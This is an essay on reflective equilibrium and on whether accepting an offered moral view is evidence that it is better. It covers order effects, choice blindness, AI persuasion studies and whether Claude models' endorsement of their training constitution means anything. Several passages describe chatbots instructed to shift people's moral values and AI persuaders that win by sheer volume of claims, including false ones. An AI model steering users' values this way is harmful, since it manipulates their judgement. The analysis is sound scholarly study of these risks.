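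In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments because they were answering quickly. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways to describe it. This did not reduce the effect of order. The effect was also no smaller among participants who knew the trolley problem, who said they already had a stable opinion about it, or who claimed expertise on exactly these questions.

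They also tested the effect of wording, using a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people, and there are two possible programmes to fight it. The first will save 200 people for certain, while the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first can also be described as a programme under which 400 people will die. In the original experiment, 72 per cent of people chose the first programme when the description mentioned lives saved, but only 22 per cent did when it mentioned deaths. Philosophers in the 2015 study were no less susceptible to changes of wording than other academics.

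Later work by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, the subject of Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, produced slightly more encouraging results. They tested specialists in ethics and people without philosophical training for five known biases. Some of the biases affected the specialists too, but in some cases they did a little better.

These experiments support only limited conclusions. Two groups' averages can differ even if most people would not have answered differently in the other group, and a few minutes with two cases involves far less reflection than wide reflective equilibrium requires. But if experts who reflect are no more stable in their judgments than other people, it's hard to see why someone who meets a principle for the first time would be more stable.

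In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to cast doubt on the idea that people know why they accept a view if they can give reasons for it. They gave 160 people in a park a survey on a clipboard. Half the participants rated general moral principles, and the other half rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale. Both groups used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

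When a participant turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to a patch of glue there. This exposed the same statements printed on the page beneath, with two of them reversed in meaning. A person who had marked 8 for forbidding surveillance now had an 8 beside a statement for permitting it. The experimenter asked her to read some of the statements aloud, confirmed with her whether she agreed or disagreed, and invited her to explain why.

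People noticed only about 47 per cent of the reversed answers, even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People noticed more often when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers of 1 or 9. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions did no better than the rest.

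Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53 per cent of the participants had argued at least once for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

These people could give a reason for a view, which is part of what Hills means by understanding it. But that reason can't have led them to the view, because they had marked the opposite view. Someone who accepts an offered principle and then explains why may be doing the same thing. Her explanation is evidence that she can find reasons for the principle, but only weak evidence that those reasons convinced her.

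The result can be read more charitably. Most people can see reasons both to protect privacy and to prevent terrorism. A participant who defended surveillance may have given a reason she really did accept, while forgetting that she had thought the reasons on the other side were stronger. Her own mark on the page also looked like good evidence of her opinion, and most of us would trust that over a vague memory. Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may partly show a flexibility that suits complicated questions. Even on this reading, the reasons didn't determine which side she took.

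Other experiments have found the same failure to notice, known as choice blindness, in many kinds of choice. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people may even come to like an option more after being fooled into thinking they chose it. However, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, which used political statements in Argentina, found that people were less confident in reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the reversal, and that their voting intentions didn't change. Some trace of the original view apparently survives, so a person who can defend a new view but feels oddly unsure of it may have good reason to hesitate before accepting it.

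Advice can also be as effective without reasons as with them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that a chatbot's advice about sacrificing one person to save five influenced people whether or not it came with an argument.

Reasons probably do affect what people accept. In the experiments on the transplant case, the story changed people's opinion of a principle that it really does count against, and they had no one to please by changing it. The veil of ignorance experiments tested several explanations other than impartial reasoning and ruled them out. But people also respond to things that aren't reasons, and they can't reliably tell by introspection which has influenced them.

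### Asking people whether a new value is wiser

People usually meet a moral view as an idea of what matters, rather than as a single case or principle. For example, they might hear that a parent should care more about a child's curiosity than about obedience. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested whether people could recognise a gain in wisdom when someone moves from one such value to another. They wanted to find values that an AI system should follow, and they tried their method on 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation.

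Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework instead of spending all his time at the computer. A chatbot then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and summarised her value on a card. A value here means the things a person pays attention to when making a choice and thinks worth attending to for their own sake. Slogans don't count as values, so when participants began with one, the chatbot asked them about choices they had made themselves.

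One published interview transcript shows how this worked and how it could go wrong. A woman began by writing that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she described a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said that she had since matured in her faith. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their own religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. After the chatbot tried to reassure her, she agreed to the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot ended the interview. The card in the transcript doesn't include her restriction, although it seems to have mattered to her a great deal.

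Participants then read three stories, each about a fictional person who moves from one participant's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues consider a new value wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that situation, because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

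For example, participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser about how to motivate a child. Both values can aim at giving the child a sense of achievement, and the parent may think curiosity serves that aim better. Participants did not see the same relation between igniting curiosity and creating a healthy family environment. A parent who moves from one to the other has started to care about something else, which may be reasonable but doesn't correct a mistake in the earlier value.

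The researchers connected two values whenever a majority agreed that one was wiser than the other in a particular situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 connections. It contained only one small loop, in which each value was judged wiser than the next and the last was judged wiser than the first. We would expect more loops if people had answered at random, so they seem to have agreed quite well about which values were wiser.

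Some participants also seem to have recognised a value that came from experience they lacked. In 60 of the interviews, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they gave most often, in 22 per cent of those interviews, was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers included more participants' judgements, it rose towards the top of a ranking that counts indirect support as well as direct votes, so a value gains more by beating one that has itself beaten several others. It slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. This is encouraging, but 22 per cent is only about 13 interviews, and the researchers checked only one question in this way.

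The more serious difficulty is that GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers had it make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who said yes may have recognised a better value, or may have responded to a well-made story. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A good check would be to give some participants an equally convincing story for each change in reverse, such as one about a parent who gives up igniting curiosity and comes to see the wisdom of discipline. If people called both changes a gain, we could infer very little about the values from their answers, because the stories would be swaying them.

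Klingefjord and colleagues also describe one of their main results in two different ways. In the main text, they report that they showed participants their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they say of the same result that people whose value ranked lower endorsed the wiser value over their own in 89 per cent of cases. The second claim is much stronger, because someone can think their value was ranked fairly and still prefer it to the one others judged wiser. Without more detail, it is safer to rely on the weaker description.

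The later work has been mostly theoretical. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's early account of the trial, states the aim as a single model that people across the political spectrum could consider wise. Klingefjord later raised $5,550 for the next step, which *Wise AI* describes as generating artificial data to train an open-source model. The funding page lists the grant as complete. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for structured descriptions of values, such as those in the moral graph. They want these descriptions to distinguish value changes that a person would endorse on reflection from those due to pressure or manipulation. But they call the approach "still mostly theoretical" and say that few implementations exist. The 2024 trial should therefore count as an early result, and its agreement figures as provisional.

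Recent studies have also measured how conversations with language models affect people's values, but they disagree about how long the effects last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting effects from a chatbot instructed to push people's moral ratings in a chosen direction. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports only temporary effects after people discussed a dilemma with a model.

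### Whether the views people accepted were better

None of these experiments measured whether the views people accepted were better by a standard independent of their acceptance. The researchers recorded agreement, choices, purchases and opinions about who had become wiser. Even the opinions about wisdom are a form of approval, since a value counted as wiser when most participants said it was.

After reading about the transplant, people agreed less that we should do whatever saves the most lives, whereas after reasoning behind a veil of ignorance, people became more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Someone who thinks we should sometimes, but not always, sacrifice one person for the sake of many could consistently welcome both changes. But a strict utilitarian would call the first change a mistake, someone who thinks we must never kill an innocent person would say the same of the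 second, and the data don't favour either view.

It is easier to show that people have accepted a worse view than that they have accepted a better one. Hall and colleagues could show that a participant had made a mistake without knowing whether large-scale surveillance is permissible. If that question has a right answer, a participant who rejected surveillance on paper and defended it a few minutes later must have been wrong at least once. But the contradiction doesn't show which of the two views was mistaken.

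To find out whether acceptance is a sign of a better view, researchers would have to offer people both better and worse views and compare how often they accept each. Suppose half the views on offer are better, and people accept 60 per cent of the better views and 50 per cent of the worse ones. Then about 55 per cent of the views they accept are better (0.6 ÷ 1.1), so their acceptance is almost no evidence that a view is better. If they accept only 10 per cent of the worse views, the figure is about 86 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If we know only that 60 per cent of people accepted some view, we can't tell which case applies, however good their reasons sounded.

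It is hard to decide which moral views are better without asking people what they accept on reflection. The charity choice in the veil of ignorance experiments comes closest to allowing this, because how much good a charity does with a given amount of money is partly a question of fact. Most people would agree that, other things being equal, it's better to give to the charity that does more good. But that is one of the easiest judgements in ethics, and a person who gets it right might still be unable to tell a good principle from a bad one when the two disagree about whom to help or what counts as helping.

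## How the person who makes the offer can steer what is accepted

Acceptance is good evidence for a view only if people accept bad views much less often than good ones, and how often they accept bad ones depends partly on who makes the offers. Nobody can consider every case and every rival principle, so someone has to choose which ones to consider and in what order. An adviser who makes those choices can affect the result, so he may be able to promote a bad view without saying anything false.

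### Three judgements that can't all be true

Suppose Ruth, having settled her views on giving, starts to think about runaway trolleys. She finds three judgements plausible:

- A bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save the five.
- There is no moral difference between diverting the trolley and pushing the man.

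Any two of these are consistent, but all three are not, because if the two acts do not differ morally, then either both are permissible or neither is. Ruth can restore consistency by giving up any one of the three. She will then believe that both acts are wrong, that both are permissible, or that they differ morally. Each of these positions is a possible resting point because it is consistent.

Ruth's adviser knows a respectable argument against each judgement. He can argue against diverting the trolley by using Judith Jarvis Thomson's case in which the bystander could also divert it onto himself. A bystander who wouldn't sacrifice his own life can hardly sacrifice the workman's. The adviser can challenge the judgement about pushing by suggesting that Ruth is only recoiling from the thought of laying hands on someone. He can challenge the claim that there is no difference between diverting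 and pushing by pointing out that pushing uses the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas diverting it would work just as well if the workman jumped clear.

In an invented example, Ruth's confidence in each judgement starts at 6 out of 10, and each argument lowers her confidence in its target by 2. She gives up the judgement she is least sure of, and later changes her mind only if she becomes surer of it than of one she kept. If the adviser starts with the argument about pushing, her confidence in that judgement falls to 4 and she drops it. The other two arguments then lower her confidence in the other judgements to 4. All three are now tied, so she does not change her mind, and she believes that both acts are permissible. If he starts with Thomson's argument, she concludes that both are wrong, and if he starts with the difference between the acts, she concludes that they differ. In every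 case she hears the same three arguments and ends with a confidence of 4 in each judgement.

Ruth's conclusion depends on the path she takes to reach it, and the adviser controls that path. He could also stop after the first argument, and then she wouldn't even reach the tie.

But if Ruth's initial confidence that pushing is wrong is 9, one argument lowers it only to 7, and no order in which he presents these three arguments will make her give up that judgement. He would need a second argument of the same strength to bring her confidence down to 5. Order therefore matters most when a person is about equally sure of several judgements; if she is much surer of one, an adviser has to keep adding arguments against it.

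He can also steer her by choosing the cases and their order. Suppose he begins with the diverted trolley, then describes a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only the workman's body stops the trolley from reaching them. He next describes a lever that drops a man from the bridge onto the track, and finally the push. Each case differs only slightly from the last, so Ruth may permit them all, but if he reverses the order, she may forbid them all. Experimenters have found order effects among philosophers that mainly made people harsher about diverting, which suggests that the reverse order would steer her more effectively.

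Leaving out a rival principle can be just as effective. Using the scores from Ruth's earlier decision, an adviser could truthfully tell her that the callous principle about strangers scores 0.807 and her own patchwork only 0.615, without mentioning that Singer's principle scores 0.873.

An honest teacher has some of this power too, because any reading list leaves things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of thought experiments about utilitarianism include a sheriff who can do more good by acting unjustly, and a "utility monster" that gets so much more from resources than anyone else that, under utilitarianism, it should have them all. Philosophers devised most of the examples as objections. A student who considered only these would learn a lot about what is wrong with utilitarianism but nothing about the cases that count against rival theories.

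### Prescribing the order of cases

If the order of cases can affect the outcome, philosophers could try to work out which order is best. Slavny, Spiekermann and colleagues (2020) propose this in *Directed Reflective Equilibrium*. They keep the usual rule that both principles and intuitions can be revised, but add guidance on how to order different types of hypothetical case.

They classify cases by function. One function is representation, in which a case is a simplified model, and the thinker adds or removes considerations to see how they interact. Another is elicitation, in which a case draws out an intuitive response that the thinker then uses in an argument. Ruth used the drowning child in both ways. The case elicited her certainty that she must wade in, which supported Singer's principle. She used it as a model when she moved the child ten thousand miles away or imagined a different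 child every morning.

In a conference abstract for the same project, Spiekermann, Axelsen and colleagues claim that ordinary reflective equilibrium can't settle what to change when our intuitions conflict with each other or with our principles, and that the directed version overcomes this. The journal abstract claims only that the directed version gives guidance about sequence and improves on the undirected method in various ways. The difference matters to Ruth because she could have a rule about which case to consider next and still not know which of her three judgements to give up.

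Some rules about order seem to favour no particular answer. Ruth could write down her verdict on each case before hearing any principle, which would preserve the independence Rawls wanted in 1951. She could change one feature of a case at a time. She could also go through a series of cases in both directions to see whether her verdicts change.

But someone still has to decide which features to change. If the adviser varies only whether the bystander touches the man, Ruth will probably find that touching matters little, and she may conclude that pushing and diverting don't differ morally. If he varies whether the rescue depends on the victim's body, she may conclude that they do. To choose between these series, he needs a view about which features could matter morally, which is close to what is in dispute. He could use both series, but he would have to put one first.

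So no sequence can be neutral about everything. A sequence can still be fair in a more limited sense, if people who disagree about the verdict would accept the sequence before knowing where it leads. Publishing a sequence stops an adviser from inventing a new one for each listener. But everyone who follows it is open to the same influence, so their agreement at the end is weaker evidence than if they had taken different routes.

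### Persuasion and accuracy

An adviser who needs more arguments against a firm conviction can now get help from large language models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included top performers from an online persuasion tournament and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the positions, did about eight hours of paid research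 and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Even after this coaching, none of them did as well as the AI did on average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

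The AI seems to have won by providing more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

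Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants were bad at telling which claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

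These are correlations between averages, and the limit changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so the study doesn't prove that the claims themselves caused the persuasion. It also concerned policies, not moral principles, and the persuaders argued only in favour of each position. A study in which the same AI argued for a position with some people and against it with others would show more directly how far persuasion depends on the position's merits. But the results suggest that an adviser can have a large effect just by saying a lot on one side, even if all of it is true.

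When 2,782 of the participants rated the positions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This supports waiting before relying on a new conviction, as Ellis could have done after his ten days of meetings. But people forget good arguments too, so a conviction's fading doesn't show that it was mistaken.

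In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group did, while professional canvassers raised the amount by about 7 pence. Singer would presumably welcome the larger donations, but the same persuasive skill could raise money for a fraudulent charity.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

Policy arguments depend heavily on facts, so people might be more careful with moral advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

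In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. Selfish advice led to answers roughly 13 points more selfish than generous advice did. Half the participants believed the advice came from a philosopher with a doctorate. They considered him more reliable than the AI, but he had no more influence on their answers.

In the second study, 490 people first tried out the adviser. Some used a version that answered their questions sensibly, and others used one that gave useless answers, such as advising a person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. People trusted the useless adviser much less, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much as the sensible adviser's did.

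In the third study, the AI told 663 people to choose the selfish option and gave them good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, for example that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Answers moved about 7 points towards the selfish option when the AI gave no reasons, and about 7 points away from it when the reasons were absurd. The researchers had not predicted the second result and treat it cautiously. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check a recommendation for obvious faults and accept it if it seems good enough, without weighing the reasons.

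That conclusion may be too strong. Participants could have worked out for themselves why someone might want an extra $100, so the good reasons added little. The version without reasons also restated the dilemma, including the better price. Reasons may matter more when someone offers a view that the listener could not have produced, but the study doesn't test this. However, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found the same for advice about sacrificing one person to save five, so the result isn't limited to laptops.

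People's distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect them much from being swayed by its moral advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. They did so especially when the advice was deontological, meaning based on duties rather than the best overall outcome.

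An adviser can also have a consistent bias that nobody intended. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that language models favour inaction over action in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". If Ruth asked such a model whether she may divert the trolley, its bias would push her towards the position that both acts are wrong.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it wants its Claude models to have, says that relying on AI for advice can be healthy if people's trust depends on whether the AI deserves it. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, participants' ratings of the adviser depended on whether the adviser deserved trust, but their judgements did not.

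### When the adviser has shaped the judge

Ruth's adviser has to work with judgements she formed before she met him. An AI developer can train a model on a set of values and then ask the model whether it agrees with them. The developer makes the offer and also largely shapes the judgement the model uses to assess it.

Anthropic hopes Claude can reach "a certain kind of reflective equilibrium", in which it finds on careful reflection that it endorses the core values in the constitution. The company explains its reasoning throughout the document and says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree. It also uses the document in training. According to Anthropic's announcement of the constitution, Claude writes some of the training material for later models, including conversations, rankings of possible responses, and responses that fit the document's values.

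The constitution gives two reasons for wanting this endorsement. The first is that endorsement is good for Claude. The second is that values Claude understands and endorses should be more stable than merely imposed ones, which may fail under pressure or be rationalised away. Neither reason implies that endorsement shows the values are right, since bad values can be stable too.

Other passages suggest that Anthropic would not treat the endorsement as conclusive. Anthropic warns that training may have given Claude flawed values or mistaken beliefs without Claude knowing, and for that reason asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its ethical reasoning. Anthropic would have much less need to ask this if it took Claude's considered agreement as proof that its values were good.

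An unofficial web page with the same title, *Claude's Constitution*, summarises a test in which four Claude models read the whole document and each answered 25 times whether they endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in the first sentence every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in 48 per cent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent. Mythos Preview also raised the problem that training on the document might explain its agreement in all 25 answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13.

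A model's endorsement of a document it was trained on is circular, and accurately pointing this out doesn't change that. The endorsement's value as evidence depends on how the model would have answered if the document had been worse. Suppose models endorse a good document they were trained on 95 per cent of the time and a bad one 90 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought the document equally likely to be good or bad should then be only about 51 per cent confident that it is good after a model endorses it (0.95 ÷ 1.85). Researchers could estimate the real figures by training one model on the actual document and another on a version with a deliberate moral flaw, then asking each model about both. If each preferred the version it was trained on, their endorsements would mostly reflect their training.

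Disagreement looks more informative than agreement, because it goes against the aim of the training. Three of the four models often said the weakest part was the request that Claude defer to oversight, combined with the hope that Claude agrees with the reasons. But the document also invites Claude to challenge it, so training could produce criticism as well as agreement. In its written reasoning, Mythos Preview mentioned the risk of criticising the document just to seem independent.

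Parents who ask a grown child whether he shares the values they taught him have a milder version of the same problem. They can learn something from his agreement if he has also had teachers, friends and experiences they didn't choose. Claude's training includes a great deal of human writing that Anthropic didn't produce, so Anthropic hasn't completely shaped how Claude judges the values it is offered. But Anthropic also decides what further training Claude receives, and parents have no comparable control over a child.

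### What the remedies fix and what they leave

Ruth could listen to rival advisers who attack each other's offers. This would make the advice less one-sided, because each rival has a reason to mention what the other left out. Participants in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed false claims, and a rival should help with this by pointing to a particular claim and explaining how to check it. But the more skilful rival may win with the worse view, especially if he can write five times as much. Limits on length and speed would reduce that advantage, as they did for the AI, though two equally persuasive advisers can still both be wrong.

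Rivals may also share an assumption. A utilitarian who permits both diverting the trolley and pushing the man can agree with a follower of Thomson, who forbids both, that the two acts are morally the same. Ruth could listen to them argue all evening without hearing a defence of the view most people hold, that the acts differ.

Varying the order of the arguments can reveal path dependence. Ruth can't forget the first argument she heard, but a researcher could split many people evenly among the six orders of the three arguments. If they reasoned as she did, a third would end at each resting point. Ruth could then conclude that the arguments don't settle the question and that she should be much less confident than she feels, though she still wouldn't know which people were right. Reordering can't reveal an argument that was missing from every sequence.

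An adviser could also disclose the alternatives he has omitted and say why. That would have stopped Ruth from accepting the callous principle without hearing of Singer's. But he can't disclose what he has never thought of, and he may describe an alternative so weakly that she dismisses it. A language model might be better at finding alternatives. Neuman (2026) suggests in *Justice After Identity* that language models could support wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, generating counterexamples and identifying inconsistent judgements, but warns that they may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". If Ruth uses one, she should ask for the best case for each of the three positions separately, rather than for a balanced answer.

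Anthropic tells Claude to suspect itself of manipulation if it wouldn't be comfortable telling a person how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out. Ruth's adviser would fail this test if he had chosen the order of the cases to lead her to his own conclusion. But a sincere adviser who always starts with the case that convinced him would pass, and he might influence her just as much.

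Finally, Ruth can ask people who started from different views. If someone who had always thought pushing was permissible comes to think it is wrong, his agreement is better evidence than that of a friend who shared her upbringing. Of these remedies, only this one helps when the judge's starting judgements are the problem, and it is the most useful one for a trained model. Four Claude models that agree do not provide four independent checks, because the same company trained them all.

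However, the people she asks should not have heard the same adviser. The AI in the persuasion experiments did significantly better than human persuaders in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. A single persuader could therefore bring very different people to the same conclusion, and their agreement would look like independent support. People with different outlooks can also share a mistake that nobody has taught them to question. Ancient philosophers who disagreed about most of ethics generally accepted slavery, so consulting several of them would probably not have exposed the error.

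## Whether acceptance shows improvement or only coherence

A person could avoid bad advisers, reflect with perfect care and still end up with a terrible moral view. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath base an objection to reflective equilibrium on this possibility in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (*Philosophical Perspectives*, 2010). If they are right, someone's acceptance of an offered view shows that it fits her other beliefs, but not that it is better than the view it replaced.

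### A flawless route to a terrible view

Kelly and McGrath's argument has four premises:

1. If reflective equilibrium is the best method of moral inquiry, someone who follows it flawlessly will not arrive at unreasonable views.
2. "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly" could be someone's considered judgement.
3. He could adjust all his beliefs flawlessly and still hold this judgement at the end.
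4. The judgement is unreasonable.

So reflective equilibrium is not the best method, or at least it is not enough.

Suppose a man called Victor holds this judgement. He is calm and well informed, has no grudge against anyone, expects to gain nothing from the killings and feels quite sure. Those are all the conditions Rawls sets in *A Theory of Justice*. In 1951 Rawls also required other competent judges to agree, which would have excluded Victor. But this would also have excluded the first person in a slave-owning society to judge that slavery was wrong.

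The later conditions can also exclude good judgements. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson takes up Kelly and McGrath's point that if we set aside judgements from which the person judging stands to gain, we discount what oppressed people think about their own oppression. We would then exclude an enslaved man's judgement about slavery but keep Victor's judgement about random killing.

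Victor now hears the principle that killing innocent people is always wrong. He is surer of his judgement than of the principle, so he adds an exception, much as the woman who imagined an armed man at her door did with her rule about lying. He reads Kant and Mill, follows their arguments and finds their premises less convincing than his own view. In the end, none of his beliefs conflict. It is hard to imagine a real person like this, but the argument works as long as such a person is possible. There are also less extreme examples in history, since some of the judges who sent heretics to be burned were learned, sincere and consistent.

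The obvious repair is to admit only starting judgements that are reasonable to hold, but then much of the justification comes from whatever makes them reasonable. That can't be equilibrium, because the person hasn't reached it yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the method reject the repair because they think people should work out what counts as a justified belief during reflection, with all the relevant theories in view. A strict filter would also remove too much. The philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian held that a rational person drops a belief after looking for evidence and finding none. That standard could exclude the judgement that pain is bad, since hardly anyone could give evidence for it without relying on some other moral judgement.

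Kelly and McGrath also compare people who seek equilibrium with Bayesian reasoners, who need not converge if they start from different points. A Bayesian begins with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Among people who follow the rule correctly, someone who began at 50 per cent moves to about 91 per cent, someone who began at 1 per cent moves to about 9 per cent, and someone who began at zero stays there.

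The comparison with Bayesianism helps the defenders in one way, since it suggests that a method can be rational even if the people who follow it end up disagreeing. But following Bayes's rule doesn't make every starting probability sensible. Enough outside evidence will usually correct a Bayesian's bad starting probabilities, unless they were zero. Victor's new moral evidence, however, consists mostly of his own further judgements. If he judges each new case as he judged the old ones, more reflection will only make him more confident.

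### Whether confidence is a sign of credibility

Richard Brandt had already raised the underlying problem in 1979, when he complained that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief corresponds to its credibility. Without such a reason, a set of moral beliefs could be coherent and still be fiction, like the chapters of a detective novel.

Brandt's complaint applies even to the simplest kind of adjustment. Suppose a woman discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other, so at least one is false. If she drops a false one and keeps a true one, her views improve. If she drops the true one, she is worse off, because she still holds the false one and no longer has the contradiction to help her notice it. She will normally drop the belief she is less sure of, so removing contradictions improves her views only if she tends to be surer of true beliefs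 than of false ones.

Sometimes we trust a judgement less after learning where it comes from. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that people recoil from pushing a man off a bridge because their ancestors faced violence at close quarters for millions of years, whereas nobody could kill by diverting a trolley until recently. He sees no moral significance in how long a way of killing has existed, so he gives the reaction no weight. In wide equilibrium, a person can accept this explanation as a background theory and revise her judgement about the bridge. But she can't learn from this kind of explanation which judgements to trust instead. Evolution presumably also explains why people think their children's suffering is terrible, and few would give up that belief after learning this.

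The Stanford Encyclopedia's main reply to Brandt is that he looks at the starting judgements and neglects the process. Someone who has compared her views with rival principles and arguments usually has a more credible position than someone whose views cover only a few cases and contradict each other even in those. That is true of most people we know, but it may be because, unlike Victor, they start with many sensible judgements.

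Scanlon defends the method but concedes that even if we grant that someone is well informed and has sought equilibrium conscientiously, we needn't think she is justified in accepting the resulting principles, still less that the principles themselves are justified. When another person's equilibrium differs from ours, we should find out where our reasoning diverged. Perhaps we began with different judgements, considered different principles or resolved a conflict differently. At each point of difference, we ask who decided better and whether we should now change our minds. If we find no fault with how either of us reached equilibrium, Scanlon thinks we should conclude that the two conflicting views are equally justified. He regards this as pluralism, not relativism.

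When we apply this advice to Victor, we return to his first judgement and conclude that he went wrong there. Victor can follow the same steps and conclude that we went wrong. Scanlon's procedure lets us reject Victor's view without claiming that he made a mistake in reasoning, but we reject it by relying on our own moral judgements. So we weren't using acceptance on reflection to tell good views from bad ones.

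Carl Knight compares people like Victor with a scientist who won't give up creationism whatever he finds. The scientist's conclusions are unreasonable although he seems to follow scientific procedure, and nobody blames the procedure. The comparison is helpful, but it fits a stubborn man better than it fits Victor. The scientist is refusing to do something that science requires, whereas Victor is willing to revise any of his beliefs and has met nothing that changes his mind. The scientist's colleagues can also show him fossils, which he didn't produce and can't adjust.

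A defender could instead say that Victor's belief is reasonable given where he started, even though it is false. That would answer the charge that the method produces unreasonable views, but the defender would have to admit that reasonable reflection can lead a person to a view much worse than the ones most people hold without reflecting.

### Disputes about method

Some philosophers would exclude Victor by adopting a different method, for example one that trusts certain kinds of judgement more than others. McPherson objects that reflective equilibrium doesn't help us choose among such methods. He thinks a theory of method in ethics should be plausible, answer serious doubts about whether moral inquiry can succeed, and settle the main disputes about how to conduct it. In his view, Rawls's theory meets none of these requirements.

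These disputes affect which moral theories people can readily defend. Trusting plausible general principles over verdicts on particular cases, especially outlandish ones, makes it easier to defend standard forms of consequentialism, which hold that what matters is how good the outcomes are. It makes it harder to defend the philosopher Frances Kamm's complex principles about permissible harm. Reflective equilibrium gives no automatic priority to either principles or cases, which can look like taking a side. But its wide form requires people to consider every reasonable argument, including arguments about method.

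McPherson's example is an argument by the psychologist Joshua Greene that typical deontological judgements are rationalisations after the fact. McPherson thinks the argument is unsound, but reasonable enough that anyone seeking wide equilibrium has to consider it. If Ruth accepts it, she can no longer use her judgement that nobody may push the man off the bridge as a starting point, but she can if she rejects it. Reflective equilibrium requires her to consider Greene's argument but gives her no way to decide whether it is right. McPherson concludes that the method makes disputes about method part of what she must consider, without resolving them.

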